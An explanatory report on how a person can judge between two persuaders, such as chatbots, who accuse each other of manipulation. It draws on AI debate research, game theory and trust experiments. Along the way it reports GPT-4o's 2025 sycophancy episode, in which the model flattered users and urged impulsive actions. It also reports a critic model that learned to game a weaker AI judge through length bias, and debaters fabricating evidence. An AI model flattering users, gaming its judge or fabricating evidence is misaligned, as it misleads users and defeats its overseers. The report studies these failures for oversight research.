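# How well people judge between two persuaders who accuse each other of manipulation

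## What is being asked of the arbiter?

A person who asks two AI systems the same question can get opposite answers, and each system may warn her that the other is manipulating her. For example, a bakery owner wants to leave a three-year supply contract after eighteen months. According to System A, the termination clause lets her leave with sixty days' notice, but according to System B, it binds her until the end of the term unless the supplier defaults. When she shows each system the other's answer, A replies that B is frightening her into staying, and B replies that A is telling her what she wants to hear.

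Research relevant to disputes like this one comes from AI safety, the psychology of persuasion and the study of courts, which use different terms. This report calls the person who must decide which side to believe the arbiter (the term is "judge" in AI debate papers and "juror" in court studies). The sides are the parties, human or AI, trying to persuade her. Manipulation is influence that works by misleading people or exploiting their biases instead of giving them good reasons. An accusation is a claim that the other side is lying or manipulating, rather than a claim about the contract itself. An accusation is checkable if it names a fault that the arbiter can verify. For example, if B objects that A quoted the termination clause without its last sentence, the bakery owner can read the clause. "A is playing on your hopes" gives her nothing to look up, and it takes B no effort to write.

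### Three judgements

The bakery owner has to decide which reading of the clause is right. She may also want to know which system is honest, since she will probably use one of them again. Each accusation is also true or false independently of the other. She can't safely let one of these judgements settle the rest, though it is tempting. If she catches A in a manipulation, it doesn't follow that B is honest, and even if B is honest, it doesn't follow that she should stay in the contract.

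An honest side can be wrong, because B may sincerely misread the clause. A manipulative side can also be right. A may flatter and hurry her even though the contract does let her leave with sixty days' notice, so B would be right to accuse A of manipulation but wrong about the clause. Both accusations can be true if both systems manipulate her feelings, or false if the clause is ambiguous and each system mistakes the other's confidence for a trick.

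These combinations occur in practice. In the experiment reported in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), two debaters argued about a short story in front of a judge who had not read it. Most of the debaters were experienced competitors. One defended the correct answer to a question about the story and the other defended a wrong one. Papers of this kind call the debater with the correct answer "honest", whatever that debater does. Some "honest" debaters misread the story and told the judge false things, and at least one lied on purpose, thinking a lie would help the true answer win. Some dishonest debaters also convinced the judge that the honest side had lied. Such cases were rare. Of the debates that judges got wrong, the researchers attributed 8 percent, only a couple of debates, partly to an exposed falsehood from the honest side.

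Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, separated which side was manipulative from which side was right. They generated 68 debates about detective stories with known culprits. In some, the side accusing the real culprit used manipulative arguments, such as needless jargon or concealed fallacies, and in others the side accusing an innocent suspect did. If only the wrong side had used these tricks, it would have been impossible to distinguish judges who fell for them from judges who were bad at detective stories.

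### Why AI oversight raises the problem

Developers train AI systems partly on human approval. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the system to score well on those predictions. But Liu and colleagues point out that preferences also depend on length, persuasiveness and agreement with the rater's own views. Training can therefore make answers more appealing without making them more accurate.

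OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this went wrong in one of the company's own models. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Before launch, the standard evaluations looked good and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

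Irving and Askell (2019) observe in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that a system trained on human judgements might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people rate best. An accusation of manipulation against an AI system can therefore be true even if nothing in the system resembles a plan to mislead.

The problem gets harder when the evaluator can no longer check the work. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes tasks of increasing difficulty. A person can demonstrate some of them. She cannot perform others, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. In harder tasks still, an answer's flaws are too subtle for her to find even after an explanation. The paper proposes that a second AI system look for the flaws on her behalf. The first system should be free to respond, since the second may be wrong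 about a flaw.

### The bet behind debate

The resulting method is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and an arbiter picks one. In the 2018 version, both systems see a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements before a person decides who wins. One side's gain is the other's loss. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the first has no further answer, Bali wins. The debate has followed one line of argument to its end without listing every consideration for and against both places. If both sides chose their strongest moves, the outcome on that line is evidence about all the lines they did not pursue.

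The paper's central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." In one of its examples, a system called Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a million, which the arbiter cannot count. Her opponent, Bob, asks for the count in each half of the range. If the total is false, at least one of the halves must be false too, and Bob names it. Alice then has to split that half again. After about twenty rounds, the dispute has shrunk to whether one particular number is prime, which the arbiter can check. To lie successfully, Alice would need false counts that held up at every split, while Bob only has to identify a false one each time.

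Irving and colleagues express the idea in terms of complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. H stands for a judge who can carry out only quick checks. A single system that offers an argument x for the answer to a question q can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts", which make up the class NP. An opponent who may reply with any y turns this into "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts". Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". When the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate with perfect play reaches PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is far larger than NP. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy. The theorem assumes a judge who makes the final check correctly and debaters who never miss the best move.

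A person is not H, as the authors concede. They write that whether the central claim holds in a given setting is an empirical matter. In their only formal experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from the few pixels the two sides revealed. They worry, among other things, that people show belief bias, which means judging an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the arbiter already believes, Bob may be unable to change the arbiter's mind. The proposal also requires something the arbiter can check. Two systems cannot usefully debate the result of a coin toss, for example, if nobody ever shows the coin.

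Accusations are a safeguard in the proposal. If Alice tries to manipulate the arbiter outright, Irving and colleagues expect that Bob can win by exposing the attempt. But if Bob is losing an honest argument, he can make the same accusation falsely. The safeguard therefore depends on discrimination, the arbiter's ability to tell true claims from false ones, which differs from a general readiness to believe or doubt. An early reply, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), suggested that the question being debated also matters. When systems debate questions like a choice of restaurant or an immigration policy, rather than a set of equations, a misleading argument may let a compelling lie beat the correct answer.

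The arbiter's task also depends on the instructions. The 2018 paper suggests that the winner should be whoever said the most useful true thing, and that the arbiter should punish misleading behaviour once the opponent has exposed it, even if the original question then goes unanswered. That makes sense for training, where the aim is to teach systems not to mislead. Michael and colleagues dropped the rule, reasoning that honest debaters make mistakes and that it can be hard to establish that anyone lied. They asked judges only to find the answer that the question's author had marked correct, though judges still harshly punished anyone they caught in an obvious lie. The bakery owner is in a similar position to those judges, because punishing a manipulative system does her no good if it read the contract correctly.

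In 2019 Irving and Askell made the arbiter a research problem in its own right. They described debate as an amplifier, which would lead a biased judge to better answers if she adjusted when someone pointed the bias out, but would reward the debater who exploited her biases if she clung to them. If so, debate works only above some threshold of judging ability, and they did not know whether people are above it. They called on social scientists to find out, using human debaters in place of AI systems that could not yet argue well. One of their informal trials, on a question in theoretical computer science, shows why they thought this urgent. A layperson who heard the whole debate picked the liar after misunderstanding the question, which the honest expert never noticed.

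The matter is still open. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists among its unsolved problems whether people could tell which of two copies of a strong model is correct when one points out flaws in the other's argument. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, call the human judgements on which AI training depends "strikingly under-examined". Research on machine judges has moved faster. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI model as judge. The judge's verdicts stayed in line with the correct answers for much longer when training included a critic. However, when the critic could write at any length, it learned to win almost every time by exploiting the judge's bias towards long answers.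 This is an example of judge hacking, which means winning the verdict by exploiting the arbiter's errors instead of by being right. A limit of 150 words or fewer stopped it. The result supports the 2018 bet for only one kind of arbiter, a machine.

### How experimenters keep score

To test whether an opponent helps, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system or human expert is assigned the right or the wrong answer and argues for it while the arbiter asks questions. Michael and colleagues assigned the wrong answer half the time and meant the arrangement as a worst case of training on human approval. Someone deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is also in a consultancy, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, though a commercial chatbot is presumably right more than half the time. Consultancy and most debate experiments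 assign the answers to be defended, whereas in the 2018 proposal both systems chose what to argue and could even agree, so neither had to defend a falsehood.

Most of these experiments also create an information gap by letting the two sides see material that the arbiter can't. Irving and colleagues recommended this as a stand-in for superior intelligence. In the New York University study, the debaters had the whole story, while the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software certified as genuine, at most about 2 percent of the text per round. The bakery owner, by contrast, has the whole contract but lacks the skill to understand it, so results from hidden-text experiments apply only partly to her.

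With two possible answers, guessing gives 50 percent, provided the experimenter has balanced which side is right. In a small sample, an arbiter can do well by luck, since someone who guesses ten times will get seven or more right about one time in six. A count of right answers also doesn't show how sure people were. Michael and colleagues therefore asked judges for probabilities and scored them by the formula log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge prolonged the debate. This formula heavily penalizes confidence in the wrong answer. A judge who stops at once scores −1 at fifty-fifty, −0.15 with 90 percent on the right answer, and −3.3 with 90 percent on the wrong one.

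Even a score well above 50 percent means little unless we know how the same people do unaided, since they may have known the answer already. Experimenters deal with this in different ways. Michael and colleagues chose obscure fictional stories, and in 91 percent of debates their judges began between 45 and 55 percent. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added a condition in which the judge, an AI model, answers without help. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked each person for an answer before and after the debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, a gain of sixteen points, although the final figure alone looks barely better than guessing. Tossing a coin would have gained them nearly nine of those points by raising their accuracy to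 50 percent.

Skipping this step has misled researchers before. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show that simple oversight methods work. They concluded that the human evaluators had probably contributed knowledge the AI models lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

### What evidence there is

Experiments on AI debate use questions with known answers, so researchers can measure whether arbiters reach the right one. Most of these experiments do not control whether debaters accuse each other of lying, so when an arbiter gets an answer wrong, researchers cannot tell whether an accusation caused the error.

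In research on accusations and warnings, by contrast, the experimenter decides who hears an attack on a source, and can measure how far the attack lowers belief or trust. But most of these studies give people no correct answer to find, so the data cannot show whether a fall in trust is good sense or a mistake.

Studies of jurors are the closest human parallel to the bakery owner's situation, because laypeople must decide a technical question on which two qualified experts disagree. Most of the researchers do not know the true verdict. They can report that jurors favoured one expert, or that a change in the testimony shifted the verdict, but they cannot tell whether the outcome was more just as a result. Irving and Askell had the same problem when they planned experiments on debate, because they could not measure whether debate reached the truth without an independent source for it. They advised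 starting with questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the arbiter does not. Few studies have done that while also controlling who accuses whom, and of what.

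## What can be inferred from the accusations alone?

In a familiar logic puzzle, every inhabitant of an island either always tells the truth or always lies. A visitor meets two of them, A and B, who call each other liars. If A tells the truth, then B is a liar and B's accusation is false. If A lies, then B tells the truth and B's accusation is true. Both cases fit the accusations equally well, so the visitor can conclude that exactly one of them tells the truth, but not which one.

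On the island, she can identify the liar by asking each of them whether two and two make four, because the liar has to say no. This doesn't work on a chatbot, because a manipulative system can answer many easy questions correctly and mislead her only about the termination clause. The conclusion that exactly one side is truthful also depends on the island's rule, and elsewhere both sides may be honest, or neither.

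Probability theory and economics go further than the puzzle, but they mostly describe an ideal arbiter who reasons without error and knows how honest and dishonest sides tend to behave. Their results are a benchmark for what she could learn from the accusations, and don't show what real people conclude from them.

### Accusations that she cannot check

Suppose the arbiter knows that exactly one side is honest but has no idea which. Honest sides accuse their opponents with probability h and dishonest sides with probability d, and each side decides independently. The chance that both accuse is h × d whichever side is honest, so when both accuse, she should still think each side equally likely to be the honest one, whatever h and d are. The same is true when neither accuses.

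An accusation can be informative when only one side makes it. Suppose honest sides accuse 60 percent of the time and dishonest ones 90 percent. In 100 disputes where A is the honest side, A accuses and B stays silent in 6 (0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06). In 100 disputes where B is the honest side, A accuses and B stays silent in 36 (0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36). So if only A accuses, the chance that A is honest falls from 50 percent to 6 in 42, or 1 in 7. If the two rates are swapped, it rises to 6 in 7. The same accusation can therefore be strong evidence for or against A, depending on which kind of side accuses more often, and the arbiter can't learn that from the conversation.

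These rates are invented, and real ones would change. A dishonest side would gain by accusing more often if arbiters came to trust lone accusers, and by accusing less often if arbiters came to distrust them. This incentive disappears only when d equals h, at which point a lone accusation provides no evidence about which side is dishonest.

The independence assumption is also doubtful, since one accusation can provoke another. Suppose A speaks first, and a side that is accused always accuses the other in return. B's accusation is then not evidence of who is honest, and only A's counts. With the original rates, the odds that A is honest are 60 to 90, or a 40 percent chance.

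### Accusations that she can check

*Adversarial Decision-Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) describes a court that uses Bayes' rule to choose between two rival accounts. The court starts with odds that the first account is right rather than the second, and updates them by multiplying by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the first account is right divided by its probability if the second is right.

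The same rule works for checkable accusations. Suppose A says B left out the last sentence of the clause, B says A made up the sixty-day notice period, and the bakery owner checks both claims. Assume an honest side's accusation proves correct 90 percent of the time and a dishonest side's 30 percent, since even a dishonest side sometimes finds a real fault. If A's accusation proves correct and B's does not, the likelihood of this result is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 if A is the honest side and 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 if B is. If she started from even odds, she should now put the odds that A is honest at 21 to 1, a probability of about 95 percent.

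B's failed accusation shifts the odds more than A's successful one. A's success multiplies the odds by 3 (0.9 ÷ 0.3), and B's failure multiplies them by 7 (0.7 ÷ 0.1). If she checks only A's accusation, she gets odds of 3 to 1.

These inputs are invented too, and the result is sensitive to them. If honest sides are careless and dishonest ones choose their targets well, their accusations might survive 70 and 50 percent of the time, respectively, and the same outcome would give odds of only 7 to 3. Even with the original rates, both accusations survive or both fail in 34 percent of disputes, and in those cases she is back to even odds.

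The odds also describe which side is honest, not which side is right about the contract. If the honest side reads the clause correctly in 80 percent of disputes and the dishonest side does in the other 20 percent, a 95 percent chance that A is honest gives a 77 percent chance that A is right about the clause.

### If both sides may be honest, or neither

So far, any evidence that B was dishonest was also evidence that A was honest, because one of them had to be. Now suppose that each side independently has an even chance of being honest, and that the accusation and survival rates stay the same.

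| What the arbiter observes | Chance that A is honest, if exactly one side is | Chance that A is honest, if each side may or may not be |
|---|---|---|
| Both accuse, and she cannot check | 50% | 40% |
| Only A accuses, and she cannot check | 14% | 40% |
| Only B accuses, and she cannot check | 86% | 80% |
| Both accuse; A's accusation survives checking and B's fails | 95% | 75% |
| Both accuse; both accusations survive | 50% | 75% |
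| Both accuse; both accusations fail | 50% | 12.5% |

The last three rows use only the results of the checks. In the right-hand column, each side is judged only on its own record. If A's accusation passes its check and B's fails, A has a 75 percent chance of being honest instead of 95 percent, and there is a 22 percent chance that both sides are dishonest.

Mutual accusation also becomes evidence that both sides are dishonest. When both make accusations that she can't check, the chance that both are dishonest rises from 25 to 36 percent, or to 43 percent if honest sides rarely accuse each other, say a tenth of the time. She has reason to trust both systems less and to look for a third source, but no reason to prefer either one.

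### Why cheap talk settles nothing

These calculations use fixed rates for each side's behavior. Economists instead ask how the sides would behave if each chose its words to get what it wants. They start with cheap talk, or statements that carry no expense or penalty and cannot be checked.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a well-informed speaker who advises a listener with somewhat different aims. In every equilibrium, meaning a situation where neither party can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the speaker in effect divides the possible facts into ranges and reveals only which range the truth falls in. A builder who profits from bigger jobs, for example, might be believed when he calls a repair "minor" or "major", but not when he quotes an exact figure. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, if the speaker's interests are directly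 opposed to the listener's, every equilibrium is worth no more to either party than babbling, in which the words have no connection to the facts. This is because the speaker would use any words that persuaded the listener whenever they misled her.

If one of the bakery owner's two advisers wants her to get the right answer, her position is better in one way, because she could believe that adviser if she knew which one it was. *Nothing But the Truth?* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) describes a case in which one expert profits if the listeners answer a question correctly and the other profits if they get it wrong. The listeners know this but can't tell which expert is which. According to the paper, if one expert says "a" and the other says "b", the listeners have no reason to prefer either, so they should ignore both and decide for themselves.

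According to the theory, they shouldn't even trust the experts when they agree. Both may be telling the truth or both may be lying, and the hostile expert has no reason to give up a chance to deceive. Boudreau and McCubbins consider one way out. Suppose everyone knows that people tell the truth when they have nothing to gain by lying. The friendly expert then always tells the truth, and two matching answers would have to be correct. But the hostile expert can see this as well, so he always lies, the answers never match, and the listeners are no better off. (In the laboratory, listeners did learn something from matching answers.)

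Accusations don't change this reasoning. Like their other claims, "the other one is lying" is something either expert can say without penalty. The dishonest expert can also copy any style the arbiter rewards as a sign of honesty, such as calmness or admitting small mistakes.

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) applies the cheap-talk argument to debates between AI systems. Each debater tries to convince the judge whether or not its answer is correct, so there is always an equilibrium in which the messages carry no information about the answer. In that worst case, even an ideal judge does no better than without the debate. This result is weaker than it may seem, because almost any cheap-talk game has such a "babbling equilibrium", even when the speaker and listener want the same thing. It shows that competition alone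 does not guarantee that debate will help the judge. As the paper acknowledges, this is compatible with experiments in which debate did help.

Babble never makes an ideal judge worse off, because she can ignore it, but a real judge may believe it. Chen and colleagues had AI models debate whether another model's answer contained an error, and found fabricated evidence and overconfident claims in the transcripts. They scored each method from 0 to 100, with most weight on catching the errors. GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, scored 82 on its own but 25 when it judged a competitive debate between itself and DeepSeek-R1.

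### Penalties and verification

The political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins asked when a listener can learn from a speaker who is free to lie. In their model, a speaker tells an uncertain voter that an option is "better" or "worse", and the voter doesn't know the speaker's interests or how much he knows. According to Lupia's summary slides (2004), the speaker can persuade her without outside help only if she thinks he shares her interests and knows whether the option is better. Three outside forces can replace those beliefs: verification, penalties for lying, and effort that she can see the speaker make.

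A penalty deters lying by reducing what the speaker can expect to gain from it. Suppose he gains g from a successful lie, a check exposes the lie with probability v, and he loses p if exposed. He gains on average by lying if (1 − v) × g is greater than v × p. If checks catch one lie in five, the penalty must be more than four times the gain to deter him. Without a penalty, he loses nothing by trying, even when checks catch most lies. If the penalty is large enough, he tells the truth whatever his motives are. The arbiter then no longer needs to know which side shares her interests, but, as Boudreau and McCubbins stress, she does need to know that the penalty exists.

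It is hard to see what penalty the bakery owner's two systems would face. If she catches one lying, she can stop using it and its developer loses a customer, but that doesn't change the conversation she has already had. A developer can impose a penalty in training, as in the original debate proposal, where the arbiter is supposed to punish exposed deception. This protects her only if training exposed the kind of lie she now faces. The effort behind an accusation is also a weaker signal than it used to be. A human expert who lists twenty faults in a rival's report has probably spent a day on it, but an AI system can write such a list in seconds, whether or not the faults are real.

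### Evidence that a side can hide but not forge

The most hopeful result comes from *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986). The paper found that, contrary to conventional wisdom, competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information only under certain conditions. But a sophisticated arbiter who knows what the parties want may not need competition at all, because she can treat silence as an admission that the evidence is unfavourable. *Verification Required* (2026), which builds a test environment for AI persuaders, describes this process as unravelling. The side with the best evidence shows it. Anyone who stays silent must then have something worse, so the side with the next-best evidence shows that too, and so on.

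An arbiter who doesn't reason this way generally can't count on competition between the parties to protect her. But Milgrom and Roberts found an exception when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica give the general condition that, whatever the truth is, some party must want it known. Suppose the bakery owner has overlooked an appendix to her contract. If the appendix lets her leave, A gains by showing it to her, and if it binds her, B does. She only has to read what the systems show her and doesn't need to know which one is honest.

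The result assumes that the sides can hide evidence but cannot forge it. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, call this assumption standard and give the usual justification that the evidence is verifiable and anyone caught misreporting it faces a large penalty. An AI system can invent a court decision and its case number as easily as it can cite a real one, so the assumption fails for AI systems in general, but it can still hold for particular kinds of evidence. It held for the certified quotations in the New York University debates, where debaters could choose misleading passages but couldn't make any up. The bakery owner can check quotations from her contract by looking at it, but she can't check "courts usually read such clauses narrowly" unless she finds the cases. An accusation about motive, such as "B is frightening you into staying", isn't verifiable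 evidence of this kind.

The two persuaders must also have opposed interests, and two chatbots may not. If training has pushed both towards telling users what they want to hear, neither has an incentive to point out the sentence that ruins the user's plan. They may disagree about the clause and still leave out the same fact.

Even real opposition doesn't always help. Kartik and colleagues studied sides that may hold different evidence, or none, and that may have to spend money or effort to disclose it. If disclosure is free, each side discloses what it would have disclosed alone. If it isn't, a side with moderately good evidence expects its opponent's message to move the arbiter closer to the truth anyway, so it has less reason to disclose. Adding a second side can then leave the arbiter worse off. If sides are instead penalized for hiding evidence, because they may be found out, a second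 side always helps. The risk from expensive disclosure is a bigger concern with litigants, who have to pay lawyers to go through documents, than with chatbots, which can quote a contract almost for free.

Some recent theoretical papers design the contest around what the judge can verify. Heckett (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, assumes that the truth limits which arguments each side can make. Under that assumption, a politician who consults two economists about the minimum wage can set up a game that reveals roughly how many real examples each can draw on. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a protocol for debate between two AI systems. When one system makes a false claim, the other can efficiently find a flawed part of it to show the human judge, which is the mathematical counterpart of a checkable accusation. Honesty is each side's best strategy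 on every individual question, whatever the other side does. An earlier protocol guaranteed only that every dishonest strategy had some winning reply, which could be complicated to find.

### When distortion has a price

In a middle case between free lying and no lying, a side can distort the evidence but pays more the further it strays from the truth. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2011) models a dispute over damages in which the plaintiff and the defendant know the true amount, x, but the arbiter doesn't. Claiming an amount y costs a fixed sum plus κ(y − x)², so a higher κ makes distortion more expensive. An expert witness, for example, may charge more for a less defensible opinion.

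If the arbiter orders only the plaintiff to testify, he exaggerates by 1/(2κ). The arbiter knows κ, so she subtracts this amount and recovers the truth. If she orders both sides to testify, she gives each claim half the weight. Exaggerating then moves the award half as much, so each side exaggerates by only 1/(4κ). For example, if the true damages are 100 and κ is 0.05, a plaintiff testifying alone claims 110. When both testify, he claims 105, the defendant claims 95, and she awards 100. Both sides have misled her in a literal sense, and each could truthfully accuse the other of it, but her award is still correct.

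If the parties decide for themselves whether to testify, at most one does. The plaintiff testifies if the true amount is well above what the arbiter already expected, the defendant testifies if it is well below, and neither testifies if it is close.

What she can infer depends on κ. If κ is very large, nobody distorts anything, and the model becomes one of pure disclosure. As κ shrinks, the exaggerations grow without limit. At 0.005, the two claims would be 150 and 50. When κ reaches zero, nothing deters falsification, and she can no longer infer the truth from the claims. AI systems that write fluent arguments for any position lower κ. She also has to know κ. If one system can fabricate more easily than she thinks, she will correct its claims by too little.

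The bakery owner has a further difficulty because she must either leave or stay, with no option in between. *Competition in costly talk* (Vaccari, 2023) models this kind of two-way choice, with two fully informed sides that face a penalty for distorting the truth. In the equilibria that survive the standard tests of plausibility, each side sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates, unpredictably. When the reports conflict, the person choosing knows that at least one is false and that the truth lies somewhere in between, but she can't tell how much each side has exaggerated. The reports give her some information, but she still sometimes chooses wrongly. If the sides are evenly matched, her best rule is to follow the more extreme report, because exaggeration is penalized and an extreme claim requires less of it when the truth is already close to that claim. This reasoning fails for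 a system that faces no penalty for exaggerating.

Froeb and colleagues describe a court that is even closer to her situation, because all the evidence is in the open and the sides disagree only about what it means. If the court could rank the two interpretations perfectly, both sides would have to offer the best one, since any slanted reading would lose to a slightly less slanted one. A court that makes mistakes allows them to slant their accounts. In the model, the chance that the plaintiff's account wins is P^λ / (P^λ + D^λ), where P and D measure how well each side's account fits the evidence and λ measures how well the court can tell which fits better. If one account fits four times as well as the other, it wins 80 percent of the time when λ is 1, 67 percent when λ is 0.5, and 50 percent when λ is 0. The errors don't necessarily cancel out, because when the evidence makes slanting easier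 for one side than for the other, the court's decisions lean on average towards the more extreme and less likely account. This bias disappears as the evidence accumulates or as the court gets better at comparing the accounts.

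## How does an accusation of manipulation change what people believe?

An ideal arbiter learns nothing from an accusation she can't check unless she knows how often honest and dishonest sides accuse each other. Real people react to such accusations anyway. If System B tells the bakery owner that A is manipulating her, she may trust A less, trust B more, or start to doubt everything either of them writes. Any of these reactions could change her decision about the contract.

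Most relevant experiments measure how an accusation changes people's trust in the two parties. A smaller group, mostly about warnings, provides some evidence on whether people also become better at judging what is true.

### Trust in the accuser and the accused

An accusation can hurt the accused and help the accuser. Kennedy and Schweitzer studied this in five experiments on ethical disputes at work (*Building trust by tearing others down*, 2018). They mainly measured cognitive trust, the willingness to rely on someone's work and commitments, which participants rated from 1 to 7.

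In Study 1, 592 online participants read about a company whose best-selling glue contained a chemical that the government had outlawed over fears that it caused kidney cancer in young children. One presenter proposed harmless remedies. Another suggested, among other things, selling the chemical in developing countries. Participants' trust in the first presenter averaged 5.65 when he called the other's proposals unethical and 5.26 when he said nothing about them.

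In Study 2, ninety-nine students solved puzzles for money in face-to-face groups that included two actors. One actor exaggerated everybody's score to the experimenter, which earned the group a larger bonus. In half the sessions, the other actor told him that this was unethical. Students' trust in the second actor averaged 5.31 when he made this accusation and 4.72 when he stayed silent. They also gave him more of their own money in an investment game when he spoke up, $1.51 instead of $1.19. Their trust in the cheat was 3.20 with the accusation and 3.77 without it, though they gave him about as much money either way. All of the students had watched him cheat, so the accusation lowered their trust without giving them new information. This study is the basis for Kennedy and Schweitzer's conclusion that accusations harm trust in the accused.

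In Study 3, with 191 participants, an accuser with a clean record gained trust by accusing someone else. Making an accusation did not improve the accuser's reputation when he had made an unethical proposal himself, but the difference between the two cases narrowly missed statistical significance. Study 5, with 140 participants, described an executive who gave an expensive watch to a safety official. A friend who called the gift unethical gained trust even when the executive had meant it as a present between friends, and gained more when he had meant it as a bribe.

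Study 4 comes closest to the bakery owner's position, because its 568 participants heard the accusation before they could check it. One presenter either told another "Your solutions are not ethical", made a plain factual remark about the other's proposals, or had no comment. Participants rated their trust in the first presenter before and after seeing the proposals.

| What the presenter said | Trust before the proposals were visible | Trust if the proposals proved unethical | Trust if the proposals proved ethical |
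|---|---|---|---|
| No comment | 4.14 | 4.13 | 4.15 |
| Factual remark | 4.92 | 4.62 | 4.77 |
| Accusation | 4.54 | 5.28 | 3.94 |

While nobody could check the accusation, the accuser was trusted more than if he had said nothing, but less than if he had made the factual remark. Once the accusation proved false, he lost that extra trust, but he was not trusted significantly less than if he had stayed silent. A side that expects few checks therefore has little to lose by accusing, though it might do better with an accurate remark about the contract, if it has one.

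According to Kennedy and Schweitzer, accusers gain trust when observers think they are defending a moral standard, but gain nothing when observers suspect an ulterior motive. Hypocrisy and false accusations are both signs of such a motive. However, the accusers in the five studies had no obvious stake in the dispute, unlike a rival adviser. In Vanderbilt University's *How making an accusation makes you seem more trustworthy*, Kennedy cautions that the findings cover ordinary business misconduct, and that accusations may affect trust differently when accusers complain of wrongs done to themselves. Two chatbots that accuse each other of misrepresentation may fall outside the findings for both reasons.

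### Accusing others of one's own misdeed

Rucker and Pratkanis (2001), in *Projection as an Interpersonal Influence Tactic*, tested accusers who had more to hide. They use "projection" to mean accusing someone else of one's own misdeed to deflect the blame. Their example is Senator Joseph McCarthy, who called a publisher a liar and then told lies about him.

In the first experiment, 58 students watched a video of three people playing a game. In every round, all three players promised to cooperate and then voted in secret. The scores of 10, 2 and 2 showed that one player was breaking the promise, but not which one. In half of the videos, Player B complained that someone was lying. Students who heard the complaint rated Player B's culpability at 3.97 on a nine-point scale combining dishonesty and competitiveness, compared with 5.34 among students who didn't. Those who heard it also rated both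 other players as more culpable.

In the second experiment, some of the 43 students were given a reason to suspect B. Before the video, they read a questionnaire in which he said that winning and making money mattered a lot to him. These students judged him more harshly overall, but his accusation still lowered their rating of his culpability from 7.00 to 5.63. Among students with no reason to suspect him, the rating fell from 5.53 to 3.50. Rucker and Pratkanis conclude that suspicion did not reduce the effect of the accusation, but with only about eleven students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate reduction.

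A third experiment described a border war between two invented countries to 60 students. If one country had accused the other of planning an attack, students shifted some of the blame for the war onto the accused. A news report that the accuser had started the fighting shifted blame back towards the accuser, but the accusation had just as much effect with the report as without it. The researchers treat the report as evidence from a neutral source, although it mentioned only "rumors" in the media.

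The fourth experiment made the accuser look guilty from the start. Its 83 participants read about Jack, who had taken home a stolen copy of a chemistry test and then scored 93. On a nine-point scale, they rated the likelihood that he had cheated at 7.67 when he accused no one, 6.50 when he told the teacher that some of his classmates had cheated, and 6.32 when he told her only after she had announced her own suspicions. Suspicion of classmates who had never received the test rose slightly, from 2.84 with no accusation to 3.50 and 3.34 in the two accusation conditions, respectively.

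Rucker and Pratkanis then asked the same participants to predict what would happen if the boy who stole the test tried to avoid suspicion by accusing another student. Seventy-seven percent thought the teacher would suspect him more, and 16 percent thought she would suspect him less. People who expect a false accusation to backfire have little reason to guard against it. In UC Santa Cruz's *False accusations are a staple of wartime propaganda, expert says* (2001), Pratkanis advises listeners to ask what the speaker has to gain and what the evidence is. When both sides want to win, both have something to gain, so the bakery owner has to rely on the evidence.

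These results seem to conflict with Kennedy and Schweitzer's finding that hypocrites gain nothing. One explanation is that Kennedy and Schweitzer asked how far people would rely on the accuser in general, while Rucker and Pratkanis mostly asked who was to blame for a particular misdeed. Jack's accusation made him seem less likely to have cheated, but it didn't change ratings of his trustworthiness or morals. The participants in Kennedy and Schweitzer's study also knew exactly what the hypocrite had proposed, so his accusation couldn't change what they believed he had done. If this is right, accusing A may make B seem less likely to be the manipulator, even if it doesn't make B seem a better adviser.

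### When the accused accuses back

None of these experiments let the accused reply with an accusation of their own. Kennedy and Schweitzer warn that accusations may lead to more accusations. Because accusers gain trust and targets lose it, a target may try to regain trust by accusing someone too.

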